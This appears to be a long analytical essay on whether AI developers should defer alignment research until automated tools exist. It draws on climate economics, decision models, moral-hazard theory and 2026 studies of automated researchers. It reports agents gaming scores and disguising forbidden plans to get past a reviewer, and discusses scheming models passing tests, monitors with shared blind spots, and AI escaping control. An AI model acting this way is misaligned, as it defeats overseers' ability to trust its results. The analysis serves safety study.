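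Both models probably apply to some research. AI can add results without much help from people when a program can check the answers, but human understanding matters more when checking requires judgement. One reader of the post found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer already, because several convincing wrong answers usually came before the right one. Bowkis and colleagues fear a similar problem on a larger scale in automated safety assessments. The multiplicative model is therefore the safer guide for the hardest parts of alignment, though nobody has measured how quickly the usable share rises with human expertise.

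Another reader replied that even in this model, people would do better to work on scalable oversight than to spend most of their time becoming experts in a particular alignment problem. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI work that people could not check on their own, such as monitoring the reasoning an AI writes down or its internal activity, and having AI systems argue against each other. Better oversight would let developers use stronger AI models at the same level of risk, and it would help with every alignment problem.

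Suppose AI produces 1,000 units of research on each of ten problems, and people can use a fifth of it. An expert who raises the usable share for one problem from 20 to 30 percent adds 100 usable units. An oversight method that raises it from 20 to 22 percent for all ten adds 200. Oversight is the better choice as long as its effect on each problem is more than a tenth of the expert's effect on one.

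The post's writer doubted that "the same level of risk" means anything, because experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost one. Without deeper scientific progress, the writer argued, nobody can show that a monitor has lowered that chance. The reader answered that thorough testing would bring people closer to agreement about a particular model in a particular setting. The reader also suggested comparing two plans that worry the safety team equally, but the writer was not convinced by either point.

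I think a narrower form of the reply survives this objection. Researchers can test an oversight method by planting known errors in AI research and counting how many it catches. The results would help them judge how much AI work they can use, though not how likely a catastrophe is. They would still need some subject experts to decide which errors are worth planting.

The same reader suggested three kinds of work for the period before AI takes over most research. The first is solving the problems that stand in the way of using AI researchers safely. The second is work that AI will not speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual research. The third is looking for problems that a few years of effort could turn into something AI can finish, and the reader gave the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as an example.

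### Building the tools early

A developer can build the procedure for a project now and use later models to carry it out, rather than doing the whole project by hand or waiting for a model that can do it. People can automate a fixed procedure long before AI can decide what to research. A team that has already built a procedure for writing safety tests or training monitors can use each new model in it as soon as the model is ready. Otherwise, the team will spend the new model's first months building the procedure while colleagues use the same model to develop its successor.

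Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends speeding up useful tools in this way. People can collect examples of good alignment research for training future systems, write tests of how well a model does such research, and persuade companies to set aside computing power for it. Forethought expects commercial demand to produce most of the valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible, so this work may bring them forward by only weeks or months in some cases. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can mean that a safeguard is ready before the danger it addresses.

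Forethought accepts that this makes some present work obsolete. If people can realistically wait and have something done with little effort later, they can use the time for something else. That is a good reason to drop a project that a better model will finish in an afternoon. It does not apply to preparing for that model, which has to be done first. Much of the preparation will also become obsolete, but a tool that helps for six months may still be worth building if risk is highest during those months.

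### What climate economics found about waiting for technology

Economists had a similar argument about greenhouse gases in the 1990s. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, had published illustrative paths for stabilising carbon dioxide levels in the air. *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations* (Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, 1996) proposed different paths that took the world economy into account. Emissions stay higher for some decades and fall more steeply later, but the concentration ends up at much the same level. Early cuts would force owners to scrap power plants with years of use left.

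Other economists disagreed about how far this argument went. *Climate change policy targets and the role of technological change* (2000) summarises the dispute. Wigley and his co-authors concluded that deferring cuts for many years would be a cheaper way to meet limits above 450 parts per million. Michael Grubb argued for starting some cuts immediately to meet limits below 550. They therefore disagreed about limits between 450 and 550. In a later overview, *The Timing of CO2 Emissions Abatement* (1998), Grubb concluded that every economic argument for deferring limits on emissions has an economic counterargument.

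Grübler and Messner (1998), in *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, tested the case for delay with their own model of the energy system. When they assumed that technology never improves and discounted future costs by 7 percent a year, they got almost the same emissions up to 2030 as Wigley and his co-authors. Using a smaller discount rate or letting technology improve with use lowered early emissions, but not by much. They still rejected the advice to wait and see, because "Technological change does not fall from heaven." They argued that the cheap technology needed for later cuts will not exist unless people start research and trial projects now.

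Technology can also get worse. Lockheed built 41 Tristar airliners in 1974 but only six in 1977, and it lost the experience of the many workers it laid off. When production rose again, the planes built in the early 1980s cost more, after inflation, than those built in the early 1970s.

The best time to act depends on why the technology improves. Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2024), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, compare three possibilities:

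- Technology may improve whatever climate policy does. Batteries developed for smartphones also make electric cars cheaper. It is then best to cut emissions less at first and more later.
- Technology may improve through use, as solar panels did. Waiting is still attractive because later cuts will be cheaper, but early use is what makes them cheaper, so the overall effect can go either way.
- Technology may improve through dedicated research, as nuclear fusion does at its present stage. It is then best to do the research early and leave most of the cuts until it has paid off.

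Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, had found the same contrast between research and learning through use, but in their simulations the effect on the timing of emissions cuts was very weak. Goulder's later literature review, *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy*, found that the studies disagreed about overall timing but all called for some immediate cuts to spur technological development.

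AI safety research depends on all three kinds of improvement. Models get better at coding whatever safety researchers do, because customers pay for it, so waiting makes sense for coding. Methods of supervising AI researchers improve at least partly through use, because people learn where AI research goes wrong by trying it on real problems. A team that stopped its own research to wait for better models might also lose the skills it needed to judge them, as Lockheed did. A theory of generalisation is more like fusion, since it will probably not appear unless somebody works on it.

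A technology that improves through use can be worth using before it pays for itself. In the numerical model of Coppens and colleagues, it is worth spending $73 more per tonne on the first emission cuts if technology improves through use than if it improves by itself. The AI equivalent would be to give safety research to an AI system while people could still do it faster themselves. Forethought recommends this because early use teaches people how to automate the work.

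The climate models postpone emission cuts but not research, except where technology improves without any research. A developer who puts a lot of effort into building a trustworthy automated researcher, and leaves other alignment problems to it, follows the fusion pattern. A developer who assumes that general progress in AI will deliver such a researcher without that effort is doing what Grübler and Messner warned against. The comparison also understates the harm of being late, because a country that starts cutting emissions late can make up for some of the delay by cutting faster, but a developer can't undo a dangerous launch.

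### When more capable models make research worth waiting for

Economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University has worked out when extra safety research does most good during a rapid rise in AI capability. His model covers 18 months, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The central equations in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, are:

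growth of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

growth of safety knowledge = σ(F) × y(s)

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, K is total computing power, and x and s are the shares that go to capability and safety research. φ(F) represents the speedup that better models give to capability research. In his main example ε is ½, so four times the computing power doubles the speed of that research. The yield σ(F) is how much safety knowledge a month of research produces at the usual effort. More computing power raises that amount through y(s), but with diminishing returns. A company that raised safety research's share of its computing power from 5 to 100 percent would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

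The danger is the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI. Part of it, h(F), comes from operating a model of capability F, and the rest comes from making a more capable one. Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge S halves both parts.

If a company pauses capability research for a short time to do safety research, each month of the pause changes the total danger by

benefit = m × A − w.

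Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. In Gan's example, at the usual level of safety research, a month of waiting at the start is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. After month 15.9, waiting another month does more harm than good, because the current model has become dangerous to keep running and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

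This favours doing the research as early as possible, but it assumes that σ stays constant and that safety knowledge never goes out of date. Gan therefore compares two possible dates for a pause of the same length. Starting on the later date is better only if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra danger during the later pause.

The extra protection can come from two sources. More capable models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to become obsolete. He tries out both in an example with a 12-month pause, where the risk of catastrophe without any pause is 75 percent:

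| Yield of safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to pause | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the combination makes a substantial wait worthwhile. Even then, an immediate pause lowers the risk by 45 percentage points compared with no pause, and waiting for the best time lowers it by only 3 more. So not knowing the best time is a poor reason to leave the research out. This result holds for Gan's numbers, but by his inequality, a much steeper rise in the yield could justify waiting even if early knowledge lasted.

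The result also helps to identify which research projects can wait. Knowledge about reinforcement learning from human feedback becomes less useful as models become more capable than the people judging them. Tests written for one generation of models often go out of date as well. This work can wait if a stronger model could also do it much better. A sound theory of generalisation would remain useful for later systems, so there is less reason to postpone work on it, even if a stronger model could find it faster.

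Waiting can also use up time that safety research needs. In Gan's example, regulators want to keep the danger below about 5 percent a month for three companies together, with no stage of development arriving more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Reducing the danger that much means halving it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. The period can last at most 30 months, so a company that learned nothing in the meantime could put off the work for at most 13 months. If research turned out to be only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not put off the work at all. If research were any less productive than that, the company could not meet both of the regulators' limits.

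He also describes a plan that would work if research were at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of that power for capability research, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At 69 percent productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

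A late pause may also fail because the danger has already exceeded the limit, which better research afterwards cannot change. Suppose the yield triples, half of the early knowledge fades, and the limit on danger is about 14 percent a month. A 12-month pause of the kind in the table then stays within the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades, and if it starts later, the danger is already over the limit. With the stricter 5 percent limit, no starting date works.

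Gan takes his main inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. He also assumes in his main example that the danger ends when the 18-month development path does. If the danger continued, research near the end of the path would be worth more because it would protect people for longer.

### A test for someone who bears the whole loss

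Suppose one party pays for a piece of safety research and would bear the entire loss of 10,000 if the research came too late. The research costs 100 now or 25 in two years, as in the coding example, and the party keeps building more capable systems in the meantime. Let p be the amount by which waiting raises the chance that the research is late.

Doing the research now costs 100. Deferring it costs

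25 + 10,000 × p.

Deferral is cheaper only if this is less than 100, which means that p has to be below 0.75 percent.

Better tools make surprisingly little difference to this limit. If the research were completely free in two years, waiting would save 100 instead of 75, and the highest acceptable chance of being late would rise only to 1 percent. If coding is a small part of the project, the limit is stricter. What raises it most is a good chance that nobody will need the research at all:

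| Situation | Cost now | Cost in two years | Chance that the research is needed | Highest acceptable extra chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the work is coding | 100 | 25 | 100% | 0.75% |
| The work becomes free | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| One-fifth of the work is coding | 100 | 85 | 100% | 0.15% |
| All coding, but probably the wrong problem | 100 | 25 | 10% | 9.75% |

The last row shows the case where the party knows after two years whether it needs the research. It then has a 90 percent chance of spending nothing, and being late matters only in the other 10 percent of cases. The nearsightedness Ord describes is therefore a much stronger reason to wait than cheaper tools are. It has also weakened the most since he wrote, because researchers can now study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

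Here p is only the extra chance of being late that waiting causes. Some research, such as checking a stronger system's code, cannot begin until that system exists. Waiting does not make this work any more likely to be late, so p is zero and there is no reason to start now. For work that takes years to think through or agree on, a two-year delay could easily raise the chance of being late by far more than 0.75 percentage points.

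The limit is so strict because the party keeps building. If it stopped and waited for the research, late research would only delay the benefits of the next system. If the loss from being late were 200 instead of 10,000, waiting would be worthwhile up to a 37.5 percent chance of being late.

The test also assumes that the party can do all the research that passes it, but a small team may not have enough people. Suppose it has time for 100 units of work now and 100 in two years, and wants to do both the coding project and a conceptual project that will take 100 units whenever it is done. Starting with the coding would use all 200 units, while starting with the conceptual project would use 125 and leave 75 for checking the results. This is the best argument for postponing coding, and it applies much less to a company that could hire more people or give safety research more of its computing power.

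In the original example, a party that defers the research must be more than 99.25 percent sure that waiting will not make the research late. The tools must arrive before the dangerous system does and do the research properly, and people must be able to tell whether the research was done properly.

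## How far the promised research tools can be relied on

A developer that defers research is acting on a promise about tools that do not exist yet. Economists who study contracts call this reliance and have worked out how much of it makes sense. Suppose a baker's supplier has promised her a new oven by June. In May, the baker can spend 100 on extra flour and advertising, which will bring in 150 if the oven comes and nothing if it doesn't. The spending pays off on average only if the chance of delivery is above two-thirds.

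Contracts cannot cover every contingency, but Shavell (1980) showed in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* that rules on damages can lead both sides to act roughly as a complete contract would have required. However, one common rule makes the supplier pay whatever the baker would have gained from a working oven, which encourages her to rely too much on the promise. She gets 150 whether or not the oven arrives, so she will spend the 100 even if the oven has only a one in ten chance of arriving and the spending brings in just 15 on average before compensation.

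Relying on promised tools is reasonable if a party that bore the whole loss from a broken promise, with no compensation, would still rely on them. The same test applies to deferral. An AI developer has to build the tools itself, so it has no supplier to sue. But other people bear part of the loss, which can encourage the developer to rely on the tools too much, just as compensation can encourage the baker to rely too much on a promise.

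For automated alignment to work, an AI must be able to do the research, finish it before the launch, and produce results that people can check. If each of these conditions has a 90 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all three is about 73 percent. The party in the earlier example had to be 99.25 percent sure. If work started today were certain to succeed, each condition would need a chance of about 99.75 percent to reach that level.

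### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's announcement that automated researchers can reliably fix alignment failures rests on a paper with a more modest title. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring, then tried again with access to all five agents' results.

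The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about a further benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

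The agents raised the score for all ten failures. Their best method for each failure also worked on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations, found less of the bad behaviour in almost every case. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise.

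Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on designing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

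A separate test came closer to developers' plan, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It brought that version to 65 percent on Petri's alignment score, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, the two models were close in ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of audit score used to judge its success.

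### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. For each question, an agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 of credits for running AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

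The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Yet the agents had done almost all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The agents had also started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts.

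The agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into problems. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they had previously argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults, although it used its whole budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have come out since.

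OpenAI's "research intern" does tasks that are better defined than these but less uniform than raising a benchmark score. OpenAI says it can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but by the company's own figures it often needs help. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but an AI classifier judged success, and the rates cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

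Outsiders have little to compare these figures with. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that the leading companies do not report systematically on how much of their research is done by AI. They add that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

### Which kinds of work the results cover

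Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) distinguishes experiments about alignment, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. Chen and colleagues cover parts of the experimental and direct work, where people have already decided what counts as success. *ReSI* (2026), a later project on automating safety improvements, also accepts a change only after it passes a fixed test.

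Choosing the right test is harder to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published at the end of October, finds that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. frmsaul (2026) points out in a November post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, that some important questions are difficult to turn into a score. One is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is the main thing a developer needs to know before building those models.

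| Kind of work | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reducing a failure that benchmarks already measure | Agents improved all ten failures in the tests by Chen and colleagues |
| Engineering for AI experiments | Agents did almost all of it unaided in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Well-defined tasks of four to eight hours | Over half of the successes at OpenAI needed human help |
| Inventing new benchmarks | People still supply much of the direction, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* |
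| Answering an open-ended research question | Experts rejected both papers in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Conceptual research and judging whether a stronger system is safe | None of these studies tested it |

A developer can already rely on agents for much of the work in the first two rows. The plan to hand over most alignment research also depends on agents doing the work in the last two rows, where the evidence is negative or missing.

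### Whether the tools will come in time

OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano warned that a swarm of AI systems could escape human control and try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If he is right, this could happen before the automated researcher is ready.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the opposite order. He thinks an AI that could take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. So for at least some time before a disaster, somebody should have a system that could do the work. The Hugging Face attack makes this less certain, because it happened when other leading models could not complete an original study. The attack was far from a takeover, but it suggests that some dangerous skills can develop before good research judgement does.

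Companies increasingly train AI on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this could make AI better at capability research than at alignment research. An automated alignment researcher might then fall behind the systems it is supposed to make safe.

Chen and colleagues expect their own method to slow down on harder problems. It is fast because each trial takes about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If each of 150 trials took three days, five agents would need 90 days instead of two. A company could run more agents at once, but each would start with fewer results to learn from.

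### How a safety assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Even a tool that arrives in time could fail without anyone noticing. Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage, and also cases where the research finds no solution, since people would at least know that it had failed. Their warning about convincing but wrong safety assessments rests on six steps:

1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly pursuing an aim of its own.
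2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to release the system and see what it does. Researchers have to run other tests, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply.
3. People make systematic errors in this kind of judgement, and an AI that learns from their judgements will make errors too.
4. The AI's errors will be harder for people to spot than those of human researchers.
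5. Even if every individual result is sound, the assessment will be overconfident if it treats related evidence as independent.
6. Later research usually exposes mistakes in science, but here a mistake could lead to the launch of a dangerous system before anyone finds it.

There is good evidence that expert reviewers miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors in a paper. Two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. AI reviewers can help. In a test on 72 student projects, they were reliable on technical faults but missed problems of interpretation, which matter most in the second step of the argument.

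Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth step. If training rewards research that looks right to people, the errors that remain will be the ones people tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think of. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. People will also have far more research to check, and some of it may rest on arguments they cannot follow.

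This step is plausible, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kirgis's markers easily found the faults in the agents' papers, and AI reviewers noticed many of the same ones. But the AI reviewers rejected every draft the agents gave them, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good paper. The markers had also spent months on the same questions, and few alignment results will have such well-prepared reviewers.

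The agents in Chen's study sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. In some others, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the monitor may have missed other cases, since it ran on the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at locating this kind of cheating.

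According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a version of a model still in training. A different test revealed it when that version readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This is a good argument for using several kinds of test.

A numerical example illustrates the fifth step. Suppose there is an even chance that the next system is scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. A safe system always passes such a study, and a scheming system passes half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that this theory has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming system would pass every study. The chance that the system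 is scheming is then about 9 percent, and ten more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

AI judges can also be much less independent than they look. One panel in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* had nine judges from seven families of models, but because they shared errors, the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If each judge misses a bad result one time in five, nine independent judges would all miss it about once in two million cases, while two would both miss it once in 25.

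The sixth step is the most important, but it does not rule out learning from mistakes altogether, because researchers can still correct errors about systems that are too weak to do serious harm. However, the plan uses each AI system to help assess a stronger successor. If, for example, each assessment has a 2 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 18 percent. Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail without anyone noticing, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

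### Evaluating alignment research like ordinary science

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of alignment research in the same way as other science. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it. Some research only has to make a number go up, as in Chen's study. "Normal science" requires interpretation, but further experiments can test the predictions that follow from it. People judge conceptual research mostly by thinking and arguing, and their record of reaching agreement on it is much worse.

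Carlsmith puts most current alignment research in the second group. People have made clear progress in physics and biology without a single score for judging the work, so he expects them to recognise good experimental work on alignment too. They would only have to judge research at the level of top human experts, which should be easier than judging a superintelligence's work. Companies that want AI to do biology or capability research face many of the same evaluation problems, so they have a commercial reason to solve them, though he adds that their solutions might come too late for alignment.

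Automated experimental research could then help with the conceptual part. Carlsmith would have AI systems run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight and other ways to check AI work, such as studying how a model's behaviour changes in new situations. People could then use the methods that passed these tests to evaluate research they cannot test directly.

Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in this approach. First, success on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them, and nobody can measure whether it does unless they can already judge answers to the harder questions. Second, existing methods that split a difficult judgement into easier ones include no way to combine the easier judgements when the evidence is related, as it is in the ten studies above.

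Carlsmith agrees that somebody has to combine the evidence about the first automated researcher into an estimate of risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do it without major new theory or much help from AI. This is his main disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues, who think experts could make serious mistakes in this step. His view is more convincing for the first automated researcher than for its successors, because people will understand less of the evidence with each generation.

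The work of Kirgis and colleagues partly supports Carlsmith. The agents they tested could not answer ordinary experimental questions, the kind he is most optimistic about, but experts could see that the agents had failed. It is more reasonable to rely on AI for this kind of research, where people are likely to notice failure, than for the final judgement that a more powerful system is safe.

### What happens if the tools fall short

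How much a developer can reasonably defer depends on whether it would notice a failure and then stop. In the earlier example, deferral saved 75. Research that came too late cost 10,000 if the party kept building and 200 if it stopped and waited. Treat failed research in the same way, and let v be the chance that the party both notices the failure and stops. The highest acceptable extra chance of failure is then

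75 / [200v + 10,000(1 − v)].

The earlier limit of 0.75 percent applies if the party never stops, and the limit of 37.5 percent applies if it always does. Between these extremes, the limit is 1.5 percent if v is one-half and 6.4 percent if v is nine-tenths. A developer can therefore accept more risk from a tool that might visibly fail than from one that might produce a convincing false answer.

OpenAI says that it would respond to an unacceptable safety risk, possibly by slowing or stopping development. It has to recognise the risk first, and automation may make people worse at this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that better automated checking gives people less reason to maintain their own skill at checking research. Human audits can then get worse even if a company keeps paying for the same number. The company may discover this only when its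 automated monitor fails and people have to take over. Any safety case that relies on human intervention should therefore explain how people will keep the skills they need to intervene.

Planting errors in research, as in a test of an oversight method, would also help measure the chance that staff notice an error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI hide the errors while a separate team looks for them with AI assistance. A developer could repeat the exercise as its staff hand over more of the checking to AI. If the share of errors they catch fell from nine in ten to five in ten, and managers stopped whenever staff raised an alarm, the highest acceptable chance of failure in the example would fall from 6.4 percent to 1.5 percent.

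## What moral hazard is, and what it is not

In the examples so far, whoever decided to defer safety research also bore the loss if it came too late. When AI developers defer it, other people bear at least some of that loss, much as an insurer does for a policyholder. Insurers have long used "moral hazard" for the carelessness this can cause, and economists use the term more narrowly than people do in everyday argument. The narrow meaning matters here because people also put off safety work for several other reasons, most of which need a different remedy.

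### From bad character to hidden care

The term "moral hazard" comes from the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) explains that insurers used it to mean a combination of bad character and temptation. They also used it for the people in whom they saw that combination, and refused to insure them. Many people at the time thought that insurance encouraged wrongdoing, and insurers defended the morality of their business by claiming that they could control this danger.

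Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into health economics in 1963. He used it to describe how insured patients use more medical care than uninsured patients with the same illness, as Grignon, Hurley and colleagues recount in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*. He saw this as a practical limit on how much insurance the market could offer.

Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that such patients were doing nothing immoral. Someone with full cover pays nothing for an extra visit to the doctor, and people buy more of something when its price falls. A short history from Penn LDI, a health economics institute, titled *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, quotes his view that seeking more care is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Pauly's comment, reprinted in *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), compares their situation to a prisoners' dilemma. Everyone may realise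 that overuse raises premiums, but nobody gains by holding back alone. He concluded that some medical costs should remain uninsured, even if everybody dislikes risk.

Arrow accepted the conclusion about full cover, but not the claim that morality had nothing to do with the matter. He pointed out that what Judas Iscariot did was rational and profitable, and still wrong. Both men's points apply to AI developers. A company can take too little care without any of its staff being wicked, but the incentives that explain its decision do not excuse it.

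Arrow and Pauly were concerned with ex post moral hazard, which involves what patients spend once they are ill. Deferring safety research is closer to ex ante moral hazard, which involves the care people take before anything has gone wrong. According to Grignon and colleagues, health economists often regard the ex ante kind as minor. No insurance policy covers pain or the risk of dying, so insured people still have strong reasons to stay healthy.

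AI developers could make a similar argument, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill their staff too. But the patient bears almost all of the pain and danger that his insurance doesn't cover, while the staff would bear only their own share of a loss to the whole world.

Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analysed insurance separately according to whether the insurer can observe how much care the insured takes. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) extended the analysis to any principal and agent, and traced moral hazard to actions that others cannot observe and therefore cannot write into a contract.

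In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run on average, but the owner sees only when it breaks down. If she could watch him work, they would agree on a fixed fee and a certain level of effort. Since she can't, the best contract pays him more the longer the machine runs, and even then he puts in only half that much effort. She could get more effort by tying his pay more closely to the running time, but that depends partly on luck, and he dislikes having his income depend on luck.

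Taken together, this work gives three conditions for moral hazard in the strict sense:

- The care that one party takes affects how likely a loss is or how large it will be.
- Someone else bears part of the loss.
- The people who bear it cannot fully observe the care, or cannot make it part of an enforceable agreement.

The last condition can hold even when the behavior isn't secret. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, note that an insurer might know about carelessness it cannot prove in court. A car insurance policy doesn't specify how closely a driver must watch the road, because nobody could enforce such a clause. Likewise, a government might know that a company has a safety team but be unable to establish whether the team did thorough work.

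These conditions give people a motive to take less care, but they do not prove that anyone acted on it. Baker criticises the popular lesson that "less is more", which holds that cutting welfare, sick pay or compensation always makes people more careful. He argues that economists exaggerate how much real insurance reduces care and underestimate its benefits. Similarly, someone who accuses a developer of moral hazard should be able to name a precaution the developer would have taken if it had borne more of the loss.

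### Why insurers leave part of the loss with the customer

The classic remedy for moral hazard is partial insurance. Suppose a fire in a warehouse would cost its owner 10,000. The chance of a fire is 5 percent a year if he takes no special care, and 2 percent if he checks the wiring and locks away the solvents every evening. These checks cost 150 a year in wages and prevent an average of 300 a year in losses, so an uninsured owner would make them.

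Now suppose an insurer covers the whole loss for 200 a year, which is the average loss of a careful owner. The owner can save 150 by dropping the checks. If all the insurer's customers do this, its average payout rises to 500 and it has to charge that much. They would have been better off taking care and paying a total of 350 for the checks and insurance, but no single owner can lower the premium by being careful, as in Pauly's prisoners' dilemma.

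The insurer can solve this with a deductible, which is the first part of any loss that the owner must pay himself. The checks reduce the chance of a fire by 3 percentage points, so they are worth the 150 in wages to him only if he would lose more than 5,000 in a fire. With a deductible of 6,000, he makes the checks. The insurer then pays out an average of 80 a year and can charge him that amount. The owner's yearly costs are this 80, the 150 in wages and his own average loss of 120, which add up to 350 again instead of 500. But he has much less protection, because a fire would now cost him 6,000.

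In general, the owner takes care if

share of the loss he bears > cost of care / average loss that the care prevents.

In this case the limit is 150/300, or one-half. If the checks cost only 30, he would need to bear just over a tenth of the loss. A heavily insured owner can therefore still have reason to take cheap precautions, but he must bear much more of the loss before expensive ones are worthwhile to him.

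None of this is necessary if the insurer can see the checks being made. It can then offer full cover for 200 on condition that the owner makes them, and he pays 350 in total without bearing any risk. Imperfect observation can also help. Holmstrom proved that in his model any additional information about the agent's action, however imprecise, can make both sides better off.

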